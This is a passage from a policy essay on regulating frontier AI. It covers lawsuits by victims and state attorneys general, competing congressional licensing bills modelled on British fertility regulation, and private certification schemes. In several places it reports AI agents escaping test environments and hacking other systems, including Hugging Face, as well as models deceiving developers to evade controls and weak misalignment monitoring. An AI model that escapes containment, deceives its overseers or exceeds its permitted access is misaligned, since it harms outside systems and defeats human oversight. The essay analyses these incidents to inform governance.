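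But litigation is expensive for victims as well as companies. Ramakrishnan does not address Ball's objection directly, but he observes that gathering evidence of carelessness makes a suit more expensive and less certain. This lowers the settlement a victim can expect and may stop her from suing at all. High costs can therefore lead to too few lawsuits as well as too many. They are a reason to simplify cases, as the malfunction rule would, as well as to protect developers.

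Ball and Ramakrishnan agree about much else. In a joint 2025 paper, they argued that a chief task of regulation is to reduce uncertainty about the risks of frontier AI. Ramakrishnan used to have more confidence in lawsuits. In a 2024 newspaper article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", he suggested that stricter regulation might be premature. He has since changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

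Ramakrishnan also worries that a developer facing a ruinous judgment might take even bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Legislatures could improve some of these incentives by adding damages when a developer failed to investigate or disclose a harm, or by making directors personally liable for a catastrophe if the company had not hired independent experts to look for risks. He doubts that such changes would be enough without regulation.

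### When the government sues

State attorneys general can avoid some of the problems that victims face, because they can sue under consumer-protection law without an injured plaintiff. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, which means they interfere with rights that a whole community shares. He called the break-in "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

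California's suit against OpenAI has only just begun. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The penalties may matter least, because if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the defendants would owe $400,000 in total, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much higher if the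 court counted each customer the company misled as a violation.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. The state's attorney general called it the first such suit by any state (Fortune, 2026). The ten counts include negligence, strict liability and deceptive practices, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). In its complaint, the state also asks the court to hold Altman personally liable. If a judge allows that claim, it could influence executives more than a fine paid by the company.

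The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can also enforce the existing ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can demand documents and testimony from companies it investigates. In September 2025 it ordered seven chatbot companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor their products' effects on children. The orders did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

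Laws against deception give companies a reason to say less about safety, because any statement they make could turn out to be false. These laws work better when companies also have a duty to disclose.

### What the suits have produced

So far, the suits have been most useful for bringing out information. Raine's family alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week to release a model a day before Google's. California alleges that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, after publicly disclosing only 27 incidents. No court has tested these allegations at trial, but they are much more specific than what the public knew before.

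The number of incidents came out because California had the power to investigate, but that power had limits. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A bereaved family would probably find it even harder to get the company's records.

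Companies have also changed their products. In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Several developers now monitor conversations for signs of mental distress. Lawsuits were probably one reason, but regulators and journalists were asking questions as well. Before California announced its investigation, OpenAI had already said it was tightening its test environments.

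Lawsuits have had a clearer effect on legislation. California now lets people sue the operators of companion chatbots for some injuries, and another new state law bars the defense that an AI system acted autonomously. Legislators in Michigan, Florida and Congress have proposed further rights to sue. Ramakrishnan notes that most of these measures respond to the kinds of harm alleged in the early cases, such as suicides that chatbots encouraged.

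Settlements provide much less guidance for later cases. The *Garcia* ruling remains public, and other judges can follow its reasoning, but they do not have to. It came before trial, so nobody decided whether Character.AI had been careless or had caused Setzer's death. The case shows other developers that they might have to face a jury, but not which precautions would satisfy one. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that tort law develops slowly because parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before judgment.

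Early settlements in the social media suits are depriving many other people of guidance, as confidential settlements over lost embryos did in IVF. YouTube reached a confidential settlement a month before a trial in Los Angeles (Patton, 2026, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*). Another Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection when Snap settled with two plaintiffs (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Both were bellwethers, test cases that lawyers use to estimate what hundreds of similar claims are worth.

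A settlement also doesn't help people who have yet to sue, and the company may not last long enough to pay them. Character.AI was worth more than $1 billion in 2023 (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), but it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It owed more than $50 million, and Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for its assets (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). The company blamed high development costs as well as legal and regulatory trouble, so the lawsuits were at most part of the cause. Anyone still seeking damages from it will have to compete with its other creditors.

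Character.AI's users have a different worry, which is that the company could sell their conversations in bankruptcy. State attorneys general asked the bankruptcy judge to ensure that any sale of data protects minors and privacy, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*.

A large verdict against a frontier developer would set a clearer rule, but legislators might override it. Alabama gave fertility clinics immunity within weeks of the *LePage* ruling. Congress also protected vaccine manufacturers from many lawsuits in the 1980s, but it set up a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines. According to research that Ramakrishnan cites, that protection revived the vaccine industry. AI companies could ask for similar treatment, and the vaccine law would be a much better model than Alabama's, which left victims with almost nothing. California has so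 far made it easier to sue over chatbots, perhaps because no ruling has yet made companies withdraw a service that many voters depend on.

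## Could a fertility-style license work for frontier AI?

In 2023 OpenAI called for governments to license the most powerful AI models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A Senate framework published that year by the Office of Sen. Blumenthal proposed an independent body to run the licensing system. To get a license for a model like GPT-4, a company would have had to test the model before release, manage its risks and report incidents. Neither proposal became law, and the federal government later opposed even the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI.

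Interest in strict rules returned in 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Over the summer AI agents escaped their developers' control several times, and by December members of Congress had written several serious bills. One of them would create a regulator with much of the HFEA's power to refuse permission.

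### The proposals in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block a dangerous one. The bills differ mainly in who evaluates the models and whether a developer must wait for permission.

The MONITOR Act is the closest to British licensing. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service, and it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would examine the models, much as private auditors examine a company's accounts.

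The SAFE AI Act would instead have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, also want civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). They published the outline on November 19 and were still asking for comments.

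The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised version the same day, Targeted News Service reported. The revised version keeps independent evaluations and the power to block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards.

Anthropic wrote its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Under it, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

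Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so this is supervision with strong penalties rather than a license.

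| Proposal | Who must act first? | Who bears the burden of proof? | Does stronger state law survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer, by seeking approval | The developer | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators, by testing the model | The developer must meet the standards; the government must justify a block | Yes |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | The developer, by getting an evaluation; the government, to block a model | Mainly the government | Yes |
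| Anthropic draft | The government, by going to court | The government | Not on disclosure, outside evaluation or incident reports |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, to restrict a model | Mainly the Commission | Not applicable |

Anthropic's court requirement drew heavy criticism. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't also require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's published ideas into legislative language and left out some of what the company eventually wants in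 law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and finds it inadequate.

Still, there is a reasonable case for involving a court, because a president could use a licensing agency to punish a company. Hashim, though a critic of the draft, describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch". All three bills put the regulator inside a department whose secretary answers to the president, so it would be less independent than the HFEA. One compromise would let the regulator block a model immediately for, say, thirty days, but require court approval for a longer block. British courts similarly review the HFEA's decisions after it has made them.

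The position on state law has shifted quickly. In June a draft from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte included three years of preemption, during which federal law would override state law, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet, but harmful on balance because its preemption was so broad. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to combine preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By December none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws, and Anthropic had promised to rewrite its own wording.

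California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which federal preemption could displace. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that preemption could take effect quickly while the federal system meant to replace state laws took years to build. ARI, an advocacy group, published a coalition letter (2026) asking senators for federal rules that would let states set stricter ones.

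### What would need a license?

The HFEA issues separate licenses for treatment, storage and research. The corresponding activities for AI are training a model, using it inside the company and releasing it to the public.

Release is the easiest stage to identify, and MONITOR would require approval at that stage. But a model can do harm before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a license that covered only release would not have applied to them.

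SAFE would cover such cases because it applies to internal use. Developers can object that this interferes with research, since they run unfinished models to find out what is wrong with them. A similar argument has begun in Europe. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act exempts such tests as research, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026).

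Britain did not exempt embryo research from licensing, and research was the part of the field that worried Parliament most. Defenders of AI licensing can cite this precedent when developers ask for a research exemption. A research license would let a company experiment if it isolated the model and kept records. The regulator would have to decide where an experiment ends and ordinary internal use begins. A workable boundary might be when the company gives the model access to its real code, data or computers.

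Licensing training would let a regulator act before there was a dangerous model to steal. But neither the developer nor the regulator knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. An official could check the data center's security and the testing plan, but would have little basis for allowing one training run and refusing another. Requiring advance notice of large training runs and a license for internal use would probably be enough.

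### Who would answer for the work, and under what rules?

Each HFEA license names a "person responsible". A frontier developer could name an executive in the same way, but the head of safety may understand the risks best and still lack the authority to halt a training run, while the chief executive has that authority but cannot follow every experiment. The license could require that the named person be able to stop any run without asking a superior. The regulator could also watch for rapid turnover in the role, which the HFEA has found can indicate trouble at a clinic.

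The HFEA can revise its code of practice without going to Parliament, and an AI regulator would need that freedom even more. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, created an under secretary of commerce for AI security and set a 180-day deadline for the under secretary to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage dangerous capabilities (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Hashim notes that Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could then tighten the rules, and that could take a long time. The HFEA has been asking Parliament for the power to fine clinics since 2023.

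*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies write a common scale of hazard levels. It bases the scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. The agencies would have six months to publish levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with safeguards for each. A weak model might then need almost no safeguards, while a dangerous one might need a heavily guarded data center. The biosafety comparison is imperfect because a laboratory usually knows which pathogen it is handling, while an AI developer has to discover what its model can do.

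The same framework would put independent examiners inside the companies. It cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in its contractors' factories rather than waiting for a weapon to misfire. SAFE takes this approach with government evaluators. Schiff has also praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies, and *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) argued that legislation must make them compulsory for every developer. But MONITOR would rely on private organizations for verification.

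Private inspectors can pay better salaries than a government agency, but they need customers. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and let developers pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock warned that such auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Even without a corrupt payment, a developer can decline to rehire an evaluator who was strict last time. Requiring evaluators to have their own licenses, as the original FRONTIER Act would have done, would help. So would having the regulator choose each evaluator and charge the developer a fee, much as British clinics pay for the HFEA.

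### Incidents and withdrawal

British clinics must report near misses as well as accidents. Whether AI developers would have to do the same depends on how a law defines an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft, unlike the state laws, did not require actual harm, such as injury or property loss, for an event to count as an incident. But the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. The July FRONTIER Act restored deception and also included loss of control and unauthorized access to a model's weights. An agent that escaped a test environment without causing damage would probably have counted as an incident under the act.

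Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters. If one escape in a hundred did serious harm, a regulator that heard only about the harmful one would miss ninety-nine chances to find the fault. Reports also have to arrive in time. Anthropic's draft would give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk, which is rather long.

When the HFEA suspended the Homerton clinic's license, it let patients who had started medication finish their treatment. An AI regulator would face the same problem on a larger scale, because hospitals and banks may rely on the model it suspends. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Throttling is a useful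 middle step because a regulator could, for example, cut off a model's internet access while customers moved to an older model.

A fertility-style license does not work for a model that anyone can download. The regulator could stop the developer from distributing more copies, but nobody could switch off the copies already in circulation. Fertility regulators never had this problem because embryos cannot be copied.

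Defenders of licensing AI can argue that copying makes the first decision about a model more important, since no later one will be fully effective, though some people conclude that licensing is futile. The defenders' argument favors approval before release, as under MONITOR, over an emergency power to block a model afterward. It also means making security a condition of a developer's license, because theft has the same effect as release. The drawback is that researchers and small companies that rely on downloads would get some harmless models later, or not at all.

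### Does AI have a line like 14 days?

The 14-day rule is easy to check, and its meaning hasn't changed since 1984 because human embryos still develop at about the same speed.

Training compute looks like the nearest equivalent in AI. A developer can estimate it in advance by multiplying the number of parameters (or weights) in the model by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by 6, the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25, operations. That is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and just below the original FRONTIER Act's figure of 10^26.

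Unlike a day, though, an operation achieves more each year as training methods improve. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations. A 10^26 rule that considered each model separately would have missed some of the best models in the world. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator would need the company's own records to apply any such rule.

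The original FRONTIER Act reduced this problem by regulating developers instead of individual models. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a company that trained any model with more than 10^26 operations became a "frontier developer" and had to provide transparency and incident reports. A frontier developer with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years counted as "large" and also had to publish a safety framework, register and undergo an independent audit every year.

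Spending is a good test of which companies to watch. Few can spend $1 billion on AI, and total spending includes experiments, which the compute for one finished model does not. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is another reason to look at all the compute a company uses. Revenue is a worse test, because a startup with billions of dollars from investors and nothing on sale could build a dangerous model. The June draft would have left out such a startup because it applied its $50 million revenue test to every frontier developer. Neither test covers a small firm that downloads someone else's model and makes it more dangerous.

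A capability threshold is more direct. For example, a rule could apply once a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen or break into a well-defended network by itself. But the developer can only test for these abilities after training, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law for relying on measures of self-improvement and loss of control that do not yet exist.

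Regulators should probably use company spending to decide whom to inspect and capability tests to decide what safeguards each model needs. Compute could still determine which models developers must notify the regulator about, since it is the only one of the three measures that is both specific to a model and known before training.

Unlike the 14-day rule, which marks where research must stop, these thresholds don't forbid anything. The nearest equivalent in Congress is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far exceeds human abilities, and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a ban needs a measurable definition of superintelligence. Otherwise the government might be able to prove that a system was superintelligent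 only after it had been built, when proof would be of little use.

SAFE could stop developers earlier. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing center, make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep people meaningfully in charge. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without human help. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A narrower bill that Whitesides's office has promoted would have CAISI track how much AI research systems can do on their own.

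"Fully automated" is a clearer boundary than "superintelligent", but a company could get around it by having a person click "approve" on a hundred experiments a day. A regulator could write a rule that is easier to check, such as requiring a named person to review and sign the plan before any large training run starts. People sometimes sign things they haven't read, but an inspector can check for the signature and ask the signer to explain the plan.

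There is good reason to settle on a limit soon. The 14-day rule was easier to accept because scientists in 1984 could not yet do what it prohibited. According to Hashim, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI systems might be fully able to improve themselves in 2027. Developers would fight a ban much harder once they were already using that ability.

### What can an inspector find out?

An inspector at a fertility clinic can test the freezer alarms and compare success rates. Inspecting a frontier developer is harder, as the evaluation group METR found when it reviewed a risk report from Anthropic. The company claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend.

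In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (October 2026) said its best guess was to agree with the section, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. That judgment may be correct, but it will need revising when models become more capable.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose, for example, that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a review passes 90% of safe models and 70% of dangerous ones. Out of 100 models, 81 safe ones and 7 dangerous ones would pass. A model that passed would still have about an 8% chance of being dangerous, compared with 10% before the review.

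Critics of licensing can fairly question the value of a license given this evidence. A regulator that demanded proof of safety might never approve a frontier model, so the license would become a ban. If the regulator accepted much less than proof, the license might give the public a false sense of safety.

Defenders can reply that weak evidence makes the burden of proof more important. When nobody can tell whether a model is safe, it stays available under Anthropic's draft because the government cannot prove its case, while under MONITOR it stays unreleased until someone approves it. A license could also certify something more modest than safety, such as that the developer guards its weights, monitors its agents and reports incidents. Inspectors already know how to check at least some of this.

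METR's review suggests that access helps. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An inspector with legal powers could demand such material from every developer, including those unwilling to share it.

### Are AI developers too different from clinics?

An AI regulator would have far fewer license holders than the HFEA, perhaps only the five best-resourced developers. Inspection would be easier, because the regulator could keep a team at each company all year instead of visiting every two years. But punishment would be harder. Closing a clinic mainly affects its patients, while suspending one of the five developers could disrupt thousands of businesses. The company would know that the regulator was reluctant to do this.

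The usual answer is fines, which penalize the company without cutting off its customers. At the EU's maximum rate, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The regulator could also block a new model without restricting older ones. A rich company could still wear down the regulator with appeals, as one license holder did to the HFEA, so Congress would have to give the regulator enough money for a long legal fight.

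Foreign competition is a more serious objection. An American license would not bind a developer training its models in China, and a slow licensing process might help that developer catch up. British fertility law has a similar weakness, since couples can go abroad for surrogacy or send their embryos' genetic data to an American company.

Defenders of licensing point out that a government can still control its own market. The EU applies its AI Act to American companies that sell there, and the United States could require a license for any foreign service that Americans use. Such a requirement would do little about downloadable models, and nothing about a foreign developer whose model caused a disaster that crossed borders. Limits on chip exports might slow rivals, but they are hard to enforce. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026, members of Congress were questioning Nvidia's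 chief executive about the alleged diversion of its chips to China.

This is therefore a strong objection to license terms that would delay American developers by many months. But it gives little reason to oppose security requirements, because a foreign rival would benefit more than almost anyone from stealing an American model.

Expertise is scarce outside the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology says it would take several years to develop evaluation methods and certify assessors. A regulator could finish its rules for licensing evaluators in 180 days and then find that hardly anyone was qualified to apply. But the government already employs specialists in pathogens, weapons and hacking, whom the hazard-scale proposal would use. Experts in how models deceive their developers are harder to find, but a regulator could afford them. Hiring 200 at $1 million a year each would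 cost each of the five companies $40 million a year, a small sum for businesses that spend billions.

Congress could also start building expertise before requiring licenses. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) proposed a federal testing program to give lawmakers evidence for later decisions. Staff would learn by running the tests, but a program that only collected evidence could not stop a dangerous release in the meantime.

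Speed is a problem for both developers and regulators. If a review took two months and a model was the best available for only six, its developer would lose a third of its most profitable period. Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to introduce, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest flaw. Developers would probably release several generations of models in that time, while the government would have to rely mainly on its emergency power to halt a model.

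An AI regulator could reduce the delay by following the HFEA, which licenses a clinic for several years and requires individual permission only for unusual treatments, such as mitochondrial donation. The regulator could license a company for two years, keep examiners on site, and require separate approval only when a model reached a new hazard level. Ordinary updates would need no review, and examiners who had watched a more dangerous model develop would already know something about it when it was ready.

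## Can licensing, private oversight and lawsuits be combined?

A regulator would not compensate people harmed by a model, even if it had examiners inside every frontier developer. A lawsuit can compensate them, but it starts too late to prevent a disaster. Governments could combine regulation and lawsuits in several ways, often with private inspectors doing part of the work. They could begin with a voluntary scheme and later make it law, offer certified developers protection from some lawsuits, or require a public license and let people sue as before.

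### A voluntary scheme as a bridge to law

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

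On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and should aim to hold a board committee meeting. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet every deadline before any outsider had checked its controls.

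Like the accord, Britain's voluntary licensing of IVF from 1985 to 1991 had no legal force, but it was more independent because the authority inspected the centers itself. Under the accord, each AI company chooses its own auditor, who reports to the company's board.

The British scheme led to a statute partly because the Warnock Committee had already recommended one, so everyone knew the voluntary authority was standing in for a statutory one. Embryo researchers also had a strong reason to want a law, because the House of Commons had just voted by a large majority for Enoch Powell's bill to ban their work. A record of orderly licensing was good evidence against a ban. Ministers promised legislation and had the votes to pass it. The wait did little harm, since scientists could not yet grow embryos to the 14-day limit.

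Only some of these conditions hold for AI. Congress has several detailed bills to choose from, and part of the industry says it wants a law. OpenAI has urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). But AI companies face a much smaller threat of a ban than embryo researchers did, so they can hold out for a law they like. Waiting is also riskier for AI because models improve so quickly.

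The biggest difference is that the White House has not promised a statute. The accord says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Congress comes to agree with Sacks, the accord could delay a statute.

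Publishing the auditors' findings would make that less likely, because voters and legislators could see whether the scheme was working. The accord may already have some legal force, because a state attorney general could sue a company for deception if it falsely tells the public that it has met its commitments.

### Certificates in return for protection

Dean Ball, the policy analyst who objects to governing frontier AI through lawsuits, would give developers a stronger reason to volunteer. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposes that a legislature first authorize a government commission of officials and outside appointees. The commission would then license private certifiers that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry.

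Each certifier, rather than the commission, sets and publishes its own safety standards. Developers can choose a certifier or stay out of the scheme. A developer that joins has to meet its certifier's standards and pass an audit every year.

In return, the developer gets a legal protection called a safe harbor, which prevents anyone from suing it in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its model. The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the certifier can withdraw it if the developer breaks the standards. The commission periodically audits the certifiers and decides whether to renew their licenses. It can also revoke the license of a certifier that ignores violations.

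Even with the safe harbor, states could still enforce consumer-protection laws, and victims could still sue over harm from a developer's own use of its model. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding people. The safe harbor would therefore not have protected OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face the following year.

Ball defends the safe harbor by comparing AI to other technologies on which much of the economy depends. People defrauded by telephone, for example, cannot sue the phone company. He also doubts that judges and juries with no expertise in AI should write its first safety standards. The telephone comparison has a weakness, because a telephone does not help plan the fraud, as an AI model might. Many of the industries with this protection are also, as Ball notes, among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas AI developers would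 get similar protection in return for an optional certificate.

### Would certifiers compete to be lenient?

Developers would choose and presumably pay their certifiers, so a certifier could attract business by asking for less. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if a lax certifier loses its license, all its clients lose their protection, including those that caused no harm. That should give developers a reason to avoid certifiers with a reputation for leniency.

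This would work only if the commission were likely to use the penalty. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $50 million a year, and losing the safe harbor would cost the developer $1 billion. The developer would save money by choosing the lenient certifier unless that choice raised its yearly risk of losing the safe harbor by more than five percentage points.

The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. A certifier with two large clients could lose half its income by failing one of them. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a certifier's license if doing so would expose several leading companies to lawsuits at once, including some that had done nothing wrong.

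Australia's accreditation of fertility clinics avoided this competition in leniency because clinics had only one committee to satisfy. Accreditation gave clinics access to drug subsidies, so it was attractive without taking away patients' right to sue. A government could similarly buy AI services only from certified developers. But an industry can still capture a single certifier. The Australian committee was close to the doctors it supervised, which became an embarrassment after the Monash IVF mix-ups.

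### Victims without a remedy

The safe harbor would leave some victims with nobody worth suing. If a criminal uses a certified model to attack a business, the business can sue the criminal, who is often abroad, penniless or unknown. To win a case against the developer, it would have to prove gross negligence, which is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness.

Ball points out that the American tort system compensates people poorly, since only about half the money reaches the victims. The federal vaccine injury program delivers about 85%. That is a good argument for an AI compensation fund, but his plan does not include one.

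Ball suggests weaker versions of the safe harbor. It could apply only below a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Or courts could start from a rebuttable presumption, assuming the developer took reasonable care until the plaintiff produced evidence that it had not. He expects some developers would then decline to join.

### What happened to the bills

A California bill, SB 813, tested the political appeal of the idea. Fathom, an organization where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, reports that Fathom hoped to become a certifier.

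The March 2025 version offered much more protection than Ball had proposed. If a certified AI system injured someone, the certificate was a complete defense unless the misconduct was intentional. The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The family could not have sued the company or the developer. Revoking the certificate later would not have helped, because the defense depended on whether the system had one at the time of the injury. (Ball's plan leaves out self-driving cars.)

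In April 2025, the bill's author agreed to replace the complete defense with a rebuttable presumption. By January 2026, the bill's provisions, as listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), included no protection from lawsuits. TechNet, an industry group, complained that the scheme now lacked "clear incentives".

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. By January 1, 2028, a state agency must write criteria for approving independent verifiers, but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A companion law requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered ones from auditing compliance with state law.

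Illinois dealt with the missing incentive by requiring annual outside audits of frontier developers. Virginia ordered a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. In Congress, a House Democrat has drafted a bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers, as reported in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. So far, legislators have shown much more interest in using auditors than in granting immunity.

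### A license that leaves the right to sue

British fertility clinics need a license, but patients can still sue them. One clinic transferred three embryos to Patricia Thompson, which was within the limit set by the regulator, the HFEA, at the time. The clinic still lost in court because it had agreed to transfer only two.

In a negligence case, the court has to decide whether the defendant's compliance with official standards is a complete defense, some evidence of care or no defense at all.

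American courts usually treat compliance with regulations as evidence of reasonable care, but not proof, because most regulations set only a minimum. Legislatures can change this, and the results are not always consistent. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked a suit over a heart catheter that had burst, because the FDA had approved the device after a full safety review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it upheld damages for a musician who had lost part of an arm after a drug injection, although the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. The outcomes differed mainly because Congress had restricted state requirements for medical devices but not for prescription drugs.

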